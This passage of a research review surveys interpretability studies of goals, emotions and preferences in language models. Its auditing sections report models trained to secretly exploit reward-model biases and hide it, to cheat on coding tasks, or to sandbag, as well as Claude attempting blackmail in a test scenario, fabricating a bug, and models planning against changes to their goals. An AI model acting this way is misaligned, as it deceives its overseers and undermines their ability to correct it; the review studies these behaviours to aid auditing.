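Here r is the immediate reward, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent values turning left at 5. Turning left earns nothing immediately but leads to a room where the best choice is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, so turning left was better than the agent expected. An agent that corrects half of each error would raise its estimate to 7. Neuroscientists have linked similar errors to the brain chemical dopamine.

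Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such errors in Meta's Llama 3 70B. The model played a text game in which it chose left or right twice per round and received its reward after the second choice. The prompt told it to maximise reward. Over 30 rounds, it did significantly better than chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8B version did about as well as chance. A simulated learner that used these errors predicted the larger model's choices better than one that learned only from immediate reward.

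The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and found a feature in layer 34 whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the simulated learner's errors. Its activity jumped when the rewards or rules changed unexpectedly. Setting this feature to zero before each choice made Llama play significantly worse and less like the simulated learner. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in that layer did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's. That comparison would be more convincing if the second feature had been equally active.

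In another experiment, Llama predicted the moves of simulated agents finding their way across a five-by-five grid. Zeroing four features that correlated with the agents' errors made its predictions significantly worse, while zeroing control features had very little effect. The agents received the rewards, so the features tracked their success rather than Llama's. In the first game, the goal came from the prompt, and neither experiment tested for a goal that training had instilled.

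The features may not be specific to rewards. Demircan and colleagues found similar error signals when Llama predicted the next item in a sequence with no rewards, so Llama may have a general way of tracking how events differ from its predictions. Such a signal can help it learn which choices earn points, but the prompt had already made earning points the goal.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

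Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, 2026) claim that a few neurons hold most of a model's information about its own chances of success. They use "neurons" to mean entries in the residual stream. They trained a probe to predict, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe did about as well when they kept less than 1 percent of the entries, and they called the entries they kept value neurons.

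These predictions are only moderately accurate. On average across four models and two sets of questions, the probe had a 67 percent chance of ranking a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong. Ranking questions by length achieved 62 percent and did better than the probe in the smallest model. The neurons may therefore partly represent how hard a question looks.

A version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning solved 75.2 percent of a set of maths problems. When the researchers set the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single early layer to zero, it solved between 1.2 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers then tested other abilities by zeroing value neurons in the layer where this had lowered the maths score least. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed by less than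 four points.

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They note that some of the selected neurons may have very large values, so removing them could disrupt the model whatever they represent. The length of the answers could also explain the results. If damage to the model gave it a 0.2 percent chance of a fatal error at each word, it would complete only 55 percent of 300-word solutions without one, but 99 percent of five-word factual answers.

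The "dopamine neurons" track how the chance of success changes from one paragraph of a solution to the next. To measure that chance, the researchers had the model complete each partial solution several times and counted the correct answers. In one example, a neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical error. The model averaged 72.3 percent accuracy on the maths problems when the probe was used to choose among four possible next paragraphs, compared with 66.1 percent when the choice was random.

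Both kinds of neuron help predict success, but the researchers defined success as a correct answer. A model could estimate its chance of answering correctly without having that as a goal, just as a student can estimate her chance of passing an exam without wanting to pass it. Telling the model to answer incorrectly on purpose would help distinguish these possibilities. If value neurons represent success at what the model is trying to do, they should then be highly active for questions it can reliably get wrong. Comparing the neurons before and after reinforcement learning would show whether this training created them. Xu and colleagues found that value neurons overlapped in two models fine-tuned from the same original, but both models may have inherited them from it.

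### Searching for an objective hidden by training

Researchers can study goals that come from training by instilling one deliberately and seeing whether others can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human judges. Marks's team taught a language model that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases without telling the user.

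Other teams, who did not know the objective, then audited the model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several teams identified the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. The audit is therefore not strong evidence that internal features alone would have been enough to identify the objective.

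Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, returned to the same model with a new tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers estimated how a small change in the residual stream h affects the final layer's stream, now or later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W norm(Jh)

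Here norm rescales the result, and W is the model's own table for turning its final stream into a score for each token. If increasing h by 1 along some direction raises the score for "chocolate" by 3 in half of the texts and by 1 in the other half, the average effect is 2. A word ranks high when an activation generally makes the model more likely to output it at some point, even if the model never does so in this conversation.

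The model with the hidden objective often had "reward" and "bias" among its 25 highest-ranked tokens at the start of its replies. This happened even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?", but most often when a prompt, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, touched on one of the biases. Neither word appeared in a comparison model trained without the objective. Both models received the same prompts, so text inversion cannot explain the difference. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to detecting a goal instilled by training.

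But the words could reflect what the model had learned about reward models, rather than an aim of pleasing them. One way to test this would be to train a third model on the same beliefs while teaching it to resist the biases. If "reward" and "bias" appeared in that model too, the J-lens would be detecting knowledge. Another test would be to remove the two directions and see whether the model still added chocolate to its recipes. The researchers also knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have had to notice them among others such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

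Developers trained a second model on documents about cheating on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat. When researchers made its replies begin with "I", words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high even for ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after training on the documents alone, so much of the signal may have come from those documents. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal, and later safety training partly reduced it.

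### Intentions the model does not state

The J-lens also picked up strategic concepts in models that nobody had trained to misbehave. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario used to test the "desperate" vector, "leverage" and "threatening" ranked high before it had written anything, as did "survival" when it read about its replacement. Yet the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Almost any reader of the scenario's emails would notice the opportunity for blackmail, so these words are better evidence that the model recognised the opportunity than that it intended to use it.

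"Fake" and "fictional" also ranked high. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which Claude said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. The model's representation of its situation therefore influenced its choice. But this representation is a belief rather than a goal, and in most runs Claude still refused on ethical grounds.

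The researchers describe a session in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to invent one. "Panic" ranked high at the comma where its plan changed, and "fake" ranked high at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. Because these words matched what the model did next, they are better evidence of intention than the blackmail readings. But this is one of a few selected cases, so it doesn't show how often the same words appear when a model is behaving honestly. The intention also arose from a particular task, and may have ended with it.

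### How much internal tools help an auditor

In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which objective to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an automated auditor does without that knowledge. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to confess to it. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

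When the auditor could only converse with the model, at least one of its guesses was correct in 35.5 percent of audits. The most helpful tool, which used another model to write many opening passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examine the model's internals helped less, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model. This was partly because the auditor did not always use a tool enough or draw the right conclusion from its output. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which covers models trained to underperform deliberately, reports that its researchers disagreed about whether autoencoder features would have helped their auditors.

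Finding a feature for an objective also doesn't always reveal much more than reading the model's replies would. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to promote an invented dessert, Lunaria Mousse. An autoencoder found features that clearly matched this objective, but they activated most strongly on passages like "Consider Lunaria Mousse", where the advertising was already obvious.

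In AuditBench, how much internal tools helped the auditor depended strongly on how the model had been trained. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. Among models with the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the auditor's success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. The J-lens results may therefore come from relatively easy cases, since one of the two models was trained on descriptions of cheating and the other had learned explicit beliefs about reward models. If a model learned to add chocolate to recipes only because such replies earned more reward, the habit might never become linked to a word like "bias" inside the model, and the J-lens could miss it.

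## Comparing small and large models

A language model's size usually means its number of adjustable weights, which is about 8 billion for Llama 8B. As that number grows, a concept such as fear might become easier to read from the activations. The model might organise its emotion concepts in more detail, for instance by separating dread from panic. Each concept might also depend on fewer neurons, or on more. These changes need not happen together, since a large model could reliably tell dread from panic while spreading both over thousands of neurons.

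### How well emotions can be read

Many emotion datasets contain sentences like "I was devastated", so a probe could succeed just by detecting the emotion word. To avoid this, *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) uses 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. In one grief scene, a woman's kitchen table is set for two, with a man's photo and a small urn across from her seat. Keeman compared these scenes with 80 texts that did contain emotion words, using three models, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

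Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a text with the target property above a text without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Emotional or neutral (no emotion words) | Which emotion (emotion words) | Which emotion (no emotion words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
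| Llama 8B, tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 9B, tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The first two tasks were too easy to reveal an effect of size, because even the smallest model scored almost perfectly. The larger models did better only at identifying the emotion in texts without emotion words. They also seemed to represent named and unnamed emotions more similarly. A probe trained on the texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.85 on Keeman's scenes in the 1B models and 0.92 to 0.94 in the larger ones.

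Keeman concludes that the models detect emotional meaning and not just keywords. His scenes rule out a probe that relies on words like "devastated", but a probe could still rely on topic words like "urn". He limited this problem by covering three topics for each emotion, so some grief scenes are about a ruined career or a breakup. But averages of static word vectors can identify emotions surprisingly well in stories that avoid emotion words, as described earlier. Testing such averages on the same scenes would show how much the models gain from context.

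Other studies disagree about whether size helps. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the method behind Claude's emotion vectors to base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B. A simple classifier that assigned each new story to whichever of 171 emotions had the nearest average vector did about equally well at every size.

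Hollowell also describes two studies. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg computed a "pain" direction in 25 models and found that it separated painful sentences from matched controls about as well at 2B as at 72B, with scores from 0.87 to 1.00. Zhang and Zhong, however, used about 400,000 Reddit utterances and found that probes separated emotions better in larger Qwen3 and Llama 3 models.

The difference may come from the texts. Claude wrote each of Hollowell's stories to depict a single emotion, and the wording contains strong clues to that emotion. When Hollowell divided the stories into two halves with different topics, simple word counts matched about 88 percent of the emotions in one half with the same emotion in the other. A 2B model can probably use such clues as well as a 27B one. Reddit comments are often ambiguous, so a larger model's better grasp of context can help more.

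### How richly emotions are organised

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for groupings of emotions in Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B. They gave each model 5,000 situations written by GPT-4o, each followed by the words "The emotion in this sentence is". They then recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words coming next. For every pair of emotions a and b, they multiplied the two probabilities in each situation n and added up the products:

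C(a, b) = Σₙ P(a | n) × P(b | n)

This number is high if the model tends to consider both words for the same situations. The researchers treated a as a more specific kind of b if b made up a large enough share of a's total over all the emotion words, and a made up a smaller share of b's total. Suppose C is 6 for optimism and joy, and the totals are 10 for optimism and 40 for joy. Joy then makes up 60 percent of optimism's total and optimism makes up 15 percent of joy's, so optimism goes below joy in the tree.

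GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, produced no meaningful tree. The Llama trees grew more complex as the models increased from 8B to 70B to 405B parameters, with more levels on average and a larger total path length (the sum of every emotion's depth in the tree). Their branches also resembled the groups in a well-known psychological classification of emotions.

These trees come from output probabilities, so they do not show how the models arrange emotions in their activations. Their shapes may also partly reflect how concentrated each model's probabilities are. If a model puts 99 percent of its probability on "joy" in every happy situation, all the other happy emotions will look like direct children of joy, and the tree will be flat. A model that also gives some probability to "relief" and "pride" can produce further branches. Researchers could check this by rescaling the probabilities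 so that they are equally concentrated in all three models, then rebuilding the trees.

A model with a complex emotion tree can still judge emotions imprecisely. When Okawa and colleagues gave the 405B model new scenarios, it named the intended emotion, out of 135, only 15.2 percent of the time, but chose the right broad group, out of six, 87.1 percent of the time. The first figure is low partly because many of the 135 words are near-synonyms, but it suggests that the tree's finer branches are less reliable than its main ones.

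Hollowell's measurements do come from activations. These are his results for the base models:

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation along the first direction | 31.6% | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| First direction's correlation with valence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Second direction's correlation with arousal | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Participation ratio | 6.90 | 7.34 | 8.39 |

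The participation ratio estimates how many directions effectively share the variation among the emotion vectors. If λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i, then:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Three directions with equal variation give a ratio of 3. If they account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of the variation, the ratio is 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6.

Hollowell had predicted that the first direction's share of the variation would rise with model size, but it fell in both the base and tuned models. The 27B model spreads its variation over the equivalent of about one and a half more directions than the 2B model. Its first direction tracks valence, the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, just as closely, but other differences between emotions account for more of the total variation. This fits the richer trees in larger Llama models, but Hollowell did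 not identify which emotional distinctions the additional directions represent.

The apparent improvement for arousal is much less certain. Hollowell measured each model about two-thirds of the way through its layers, which for the 2B model meant rounding 17.33 down to layer 17. At layer 18, the 2B base model's correlation was 0.66, almost the same as the 27B model's.

Emotions were arranged very similarly at every model size. Hollowell fitted a rotation and a single change of scale to map four fifths of the 2B base model's emotion vectors onto those of the 27B base model. He then applied this mapping to the remaining emotions, repeating the procedure until he had tested all 171. Each mapped vector was closest to the larger model's vector for the same emotion. But the same test worked with vectors computed from the models' input tables, before any layer had run, so much of the shared arrangement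 may come from the words in the stories, which were the same for every model.

### How few neurons carry a concept

An emotion direction can combine any number of neurons, so Hollowell's results do not show whether larger models are more likely to have emotion neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined individual neurons in seven sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained probes for more than 100 properties, such as whether a text was in French or a word was a verb. They then reduced the number of neurons each probe could use from 256 to 1 to see how much accuracy it lost.

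On average, the larger models concentrated these properties, which did not include emotions or goals, in fewer neurons. The trend was clear for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. The number of neurons hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and for some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

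Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two opposing processes occur as models grow. Larger models learn rarer features, some of which get their own neuron only once the model is large enough. But a larger model can also divide a broad feature among several more specific neurons. In their example, a larger model might have separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in constants in computer code and in online shouting.

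A larger model could also split its representation of an emotion across several neurons. Suppose a small model has one neuron that responds to 90 out of 100 frightening texts. A larger model might have separate neurons for horror fiction, medical worries and physical danger, which respond to 40, 30 and 30 of these texts. Together the three would respond to all 100, but the best single neuron would respond to only 40. A researcher looking for one fear neuron might conclude that the larger model represented fear less clearly, when it actually represented fear in more detail.

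The search also favours larger models because they have more neurons. The 6.9B model has about 524,000 and the 70M model about 12,000, so the search has many more chances to find a neuron in the larger model that fits a given property by coincidence. This advantage cannot explain the whole difference between the models, because it should have helped with parts of speech too.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only in one kind of text, such as French. Removing one French neuron from the 70M model raised its prediction error on French text by 8 percent on average. In the 6.9B model, removing one raised the error by only 0.2 percent. The effect was 40 times smaller, but the larger model also has about 44 times as many neurons, so each one is a smaller part of the network. The result therefore does not show that French takes up a larger share of the larger model. Removing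 the 44 best French neurons from the larger model would be a fairer comparison.

Keeman's ablations were much coarser. Each layer of these models has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which contains the neurons. He set the output of one whole part at a time to zero while the model named the emotion in a text. In the tuned Llama 1B, removing the attention part of layer 9 cut its accuracy by 91.7 percent on scenes without emotion words and by 52.5 percent on texts with them. No single removal was catastrophic in the 8B and 9B models.

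This table gives the number of parts whose removal cost more than 20 percent of the accuracy on scenes without emotion words:

| Model | Layers | Critical attention parts | Critical feed-forward parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama 8B, base | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 9B, tuned | 42 | 0 | 0 |

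Most of the parts in the tuned 1B model were critical, so its processing was already distributed over many layers, and it was fragile because it could hardly do without any of them. Keeman instead describes a shift from concentrated to distributed processing as models grow, with the smallest model relying on a "narrow bottleneck", but a bottleneck should produce one or two critical parts.

The loss at layer 9 may not be specific to emotion, either. After losing 91.7 percent of its accuracy, the model was right at most 8.3 percent of the time, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing randomly among eight emotions. A model that had lost only its ability to recognise emotions should still do about as well as guessing, so this one had probably stopped answering properly. Asking the damaged model about the topic of each scene would help show what it had lost.

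But general damage does not explain the whole pattern. When the texts contained emotion words, layer 9 was the only critical attention part in the tuned 1B model, so the model could still do the task when any other single attention part was removed. Perhaps scenes without emotion words are so difficult for a 1B model that a small disturbance changes its answer. A larger model may be more confident in its answer before the removal. Removing one part is also a smaller change to a network with 32 or 42 layers than to one with 16.

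Keeman's results don't contradict those from Pythia, because a larger model could have both more neurons dedicated to specific concepts and more ways to reach the right answer when one of its parts is missing. Single neurons would then be easier to interpret, but the effect of removing them would be harder to detect.

### Preferences in more capable models

There is less evidence about how goals change with model size, and most of it concerns preferences. Preferences are relevant because a system that chose actions by their outcomes would need some way to rank those outcomes. But a preference is not a goal by the definition used earlier, because a model can prefer one outcome to another without acting to bring either about.

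In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent rankings of outcomes in 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. In their formula, an outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

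P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the average utility is 1.5 for x and 0.5 for the other option, and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately than those of less capable ones, and the more capable models also contradicted themselves less often. One such contradiction is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25 percent of groups of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

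Utilities were also easier to decode from the activations of larger models. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it processed a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe might only detect how pleasant or desirable an outcome sounds. Researchers could check whether it tracks the model's own preferences by having people rate the same outcomes, then testing the probe on cases where those ratings conflict with the model's choices.

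Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, which the researchers think may come from overlapping training data. These models also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. The researchers call this pattern concerning, but say it does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The trend might reflect better comprehension rather than stronger preferences. Many of the comparisons plot a model's coherence against its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, rather than its number of weights. A model that misunderstands some of the outcomes will give inconsistent answers, even if it would rank them consistently once it understood them. Researchers could test this explanation by asking models to answer as an invented character with unusual tastes. If the coherence of those answers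 improved just as much with capability, coherence would mainly measure how well a model can apply a ranking, whether or not the ranking is its own.

Other research also finds more consistent choices in larger models, but doesn't separate the effect of size from that of age. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes a 2025 study of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to wait longer for a discount, in which larger and more recent models had sharper and more stable preferences than smaller and older ones.

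### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices. For Qwen3.5 9B, they predicted 93.6 percent, so a fairly small recent model can also be highly consistent, at least about these subjects.

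The researchers then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical incident, or to translate a Chinese text into English. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was selected as the best. Each comparison used one outcome near the top of that model's ranking and one near the bottom. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

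| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and none of the seven models did reliably better work for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. The results with the effort instruction show that this failure was not simply due to models always doing their best or judges being unable to tell good work from bad.

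This is a strong but limited objection to calling the fitted utilities goals. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, so a promised result can influence a model, although training to avoid helping with harm may explain this effect. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences predicted a model's donation advice and refusals but had mixed effects on task performance. Preferences might therefore influence what a model recommends without making it try harder. A more direct test of goals would let the model choose between actions with different outcomes, without asking which outcome it prefers.

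### What else differs between the models

Models of different sizes often differ in training method too. Hollowell found an especially abrupt difference when he multiplied each emotion vector by the model's table of output words and checked where the emotion's own word ranked among 256,000 tokens. In the 2B and 9B models, the median emotion word was in the top 10,000 from the first layer. In the 27B models, it started at a rank of about 128,000, as expected by chance, and entered the top 10,000 only at layer 23 of 46.

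The abrupt change could be an effect of size, but it falls exactly between the 2B and 9B models, which Google trained to imitate a larger model's predictions, and the 27B model, which Google trained from scratch. The change is also only in how well the emotion vectors match the output words. Even the 27B models' input tables arrange emotions partly by valence, so information about emotion was present long before the words became readable.

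Another problem is that wider models give a probe more numbers to use. An activation in the residual stream has 2,048 entries in Llama 1B and 4,096 in Llama 8B, while Keeman trained and tested probes on only 96 scenes. Earlier research found that probes can recover more irrelevant information from networks with greater capacity, so better probe accuracy alone would not show that emotion had become more important to the model. Researchers could compress the activations to the same number of entries for every model size, and also train probes for something unrelated to emotion, such as the kind of place where each scene happens. If the probes for place improved just as much, the trend would not be specific to emotion.

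The range of models is also narrow. Gurnee and colleagues tested Pythia models only up to 6.9B parameters, Keeman tested models up to 9B, and Hollowell tested models up to 27B. The pain study included models up to 72B but measured only one direction. Okawa and colleagues tested a 405B model, but only through its output probabilities, and Mazeika's team could apply its internal probes only to open models. Developers of the most capable systems generally don't publish the number of parameters, so outside researchers can't compare those systems with other models by size.

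The Pythia models avoid some of these problems because they share an architecture and training data. Researchers could run Keeman's scenes through Pythia models of several sizes, remove the same fraction of neurons from each, and compare the effects on the emotion and topic tasks. The smallest models might fail at both tasks, but comparing the others would show whether emotion depends on a smaller share of the neurons in larger models.

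## Arguments about future, larger models

Larger models don't exist yet, so expectations about them depend mostly on arguments about what training rewards and what a bigger network can represent.

### Why goals may become more extensive

Ngo and colleagues base their prediction that networks will represent goals much more extensively over time on three premises:

1. Planning towards an outcome is often an efficient way to use limited data, and people rely on it in many areas, especially when actions have distant consequences.
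2. Developers will increasingly design networks flexible enough to plan, with or without a separate planning program.
3. Training will push these networks towards whatever works well, including representing outcomes and choosing actions that lead to them.

Planning saves data. For example, a delivery robot in a town with 100 addresses would need to learn 100 × 99 = 9,900 routes if it learned each one separately. If it learns a map of 300 street sections and a way to search it, it can work out all those routes from far fewer facts. When a street closes, it changes one map entry instead of relearning every route that used the street.

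Ngo and colleagues also point to signs that training can produce the necessary parts without anyone building them in. For example, Freeman and colleagues found that networks trained only by reinforcement learning in a simple car-racing game learned, as a by-product, to predict the results of their actions.

But the first premise is weaker when data is plentiful. A robot that has driven all 9,900 routes many times gains little from a map, and a stored route is quicker to use. Language models see so much ordinary writing that good habits may let them perform well without planning. The premise is more convincing for long tasks. A model that works on a project for a week and receives one score at the end gets very little feedback for the amount of work it does. So the pressure to plan may depend more on how developers train a model than on how large it is.

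Models that plan more also won't necessarily have more goals in their activations. Ngo and colleagues mention AutoGPT, a program that gets a chatbot to write down goals and plans and then act on them. Such a system could pursue a goal for months while the network only worked out the next step from its notes. Anyone could read the goal in the notes, and the activations might contain little more than a copy of it. The Sokoban agent's preference for boxes on targets seemed to lie mostly in its fixed weights, so recordings of activations would miss that too.

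The prediction would look wrong if agents became much better at long, unfamiliar tasks without written notes and researchers still couldn't redirect them by editing the outcomes represented in their activations.

### From robust concepts to broad goals

Ngo and colleagues are most interested in "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. They argue that a network that copes well with situations outside its fine-tuning does so because it has learned robust, high-level concepts. It will probably represent its goals using the same concepts, so the goals should carry over to new situations too.

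Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which suggests it had learned some general representation of obedience. They add that training may favour simple goals, and that "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". In 2025, they cited an experiment in which Claude models explicitly planned beyond the current training episode to prevent changes to their goals.

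However, a broad concept can be part of a narrow goal. A guard dog can recognise strangers anywhere but may bark at them only outside its own house. InstructGPT's French answers show that a way of responding carried over from English to French, but not that the model chose its answers by predicting outcomes. Even the maze network's pursuit of cheese was partly tied to the area of the maze where the cheese had been in training.

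A larger model might also be better at learning restrictions on a goal. If it can more precisely represent the difference between booking travel and buying groceries, it can more easily learn to save money only on travel. Ngo and colleagues accept in an endnote that a network might learn a goal along with narrow exceptions.

Researchers could reward models of several sizes for saving the user money on travel, give no such reward for other purchases, and then test how the models shop for groceries. If larger models limited saving money to travel more strictly than smaller ones did, that would be evidence against the argument.

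### Does a network need a distinct goal?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that a network learns many rules of thumb that different contexts activate, and that people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They reject the idea that a goal is a distinct thing inside an AI that explains its behaviour.

One of their premises is that a network that could swap one goal for another would have to use capacity to store information that is useless for its current goal but might help with a different one. They also say that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained parts. They conclude that training is unlikely to produce a general planner with a separate slot for its goal.

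This premise seems right for a network that only looks for cheese. But each user gives a chatbot a different task, so its training rewards the ability to pursue almost any goal it is given. GPT-OSS-20B's results with swapped goals in the grid world fit this, though a goal taken from the prompt isn't necessarily a lasting goal of the network.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even a network with an internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits. If it searched enough plans, they expect it would find one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the room and never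 operate. They do not expect it to find a cunning way of preventing lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers.

The example shows that, as with the critic's estimate in CoinRun, finding an internal score is not enough to predict what a system will do. However, the example depends on a classifier that fails on unusual plans, and a score this fragile need not count as a goal under Ngo and colleagues' definition. The disagreement is partly about whether the evaluations inside larger networks will become reliable even under such a search.

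Belrose and Pope's more philosophical premise is that an agent's goals cannot change without changing what it would do in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more fundamental than goals. But people may not have tested the situation that would reveal a difference in goals. Before anyone moved the cheese, for example, a mouse heading for the cheese and one heading for the corner would have behaved alike, but their activations might have differed. Looking inside a network can therefore be useful even if goals are just patterns of behaviour.

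The essay mainly disputes a different argument, that advanced AI will probably pretend to share its developers' aims because so many possible goals would lead it to do so. Belrose and Pope reply that the same counting would also predict that networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new. Critics answered that a proper count gives more weight to simpler possibilities, which removes the false prediction. Belrose later explained that the section on distinct goals was "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accepted some form of counting. A good defence of counting would therefore not show that networks have distinct goals.

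Both sides could sometimes accept the same description of a network. Ngo and colleagues allow for several conflicting goals that interact in complex ways, and the maze network's redundant, context-dependent goals would also fit Belrose and Pope's account. But the two views suggest different results if researchers edit one represented outcome in a capable agent. If the outcome works as a distinct goal, the agent should find sensible new steps towards the edited outcome, even in unfamiliar situations. If the agent has only a collection of rules of thumb, the edit should change a few habits and leave the others directed at the old outcome.

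### More room, but more to store

Larger models have more neurons, which might make each neuron easier to interpret by reducing how many features share it, but they also learn more features, which could have the opposite effect. For example, a network with 1,000 neurons that stored 5,000 features would have five features per neuron. A network with 4,000 neurons that stored 40,000 features would have ten, and its individual neurons might be harder to interpret.

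Directions may still become easier to read. Suppose researchers measure a feature of strength 1 along its direction, while k other features of the same strength are active. If the directions are random and the activation has n entries, the other features typically change the measurement by about

noise ≈ √(k / n)

With 100 other features active, the noise is about 0.32 in a network with 1,000 entries and 0.16 in one with 4,000. If 400 other features are active in the larger network, the noise is 0.32 again. Widening the network therefore reduces noise only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the number of entries. The number of stored features does not affect the noise, because inactive features add none.

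The directions in a trained network are not random. Those for dread and panic may be close together because the two emotions have similar effects on the text, and then a wider network would not necessarily make them easier to distinguish. The argument that extra room makes emotions easier to distinguish would fail if measurements of the same emotions became no more accurate as models grew wider within a family trained on the same data. The Pythia results on neurons were mixed and did not cover emotions.

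### Do models converge on the same concepts?

Larger models would be easier to study if researchers could apply what they learned from one model to the next. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when they differ in design, training task and type of data.

They compare two models by checking which inputs each one treats as similar. For each input x, a model f produces an activation f(x), and the similarity of two inputs is

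K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

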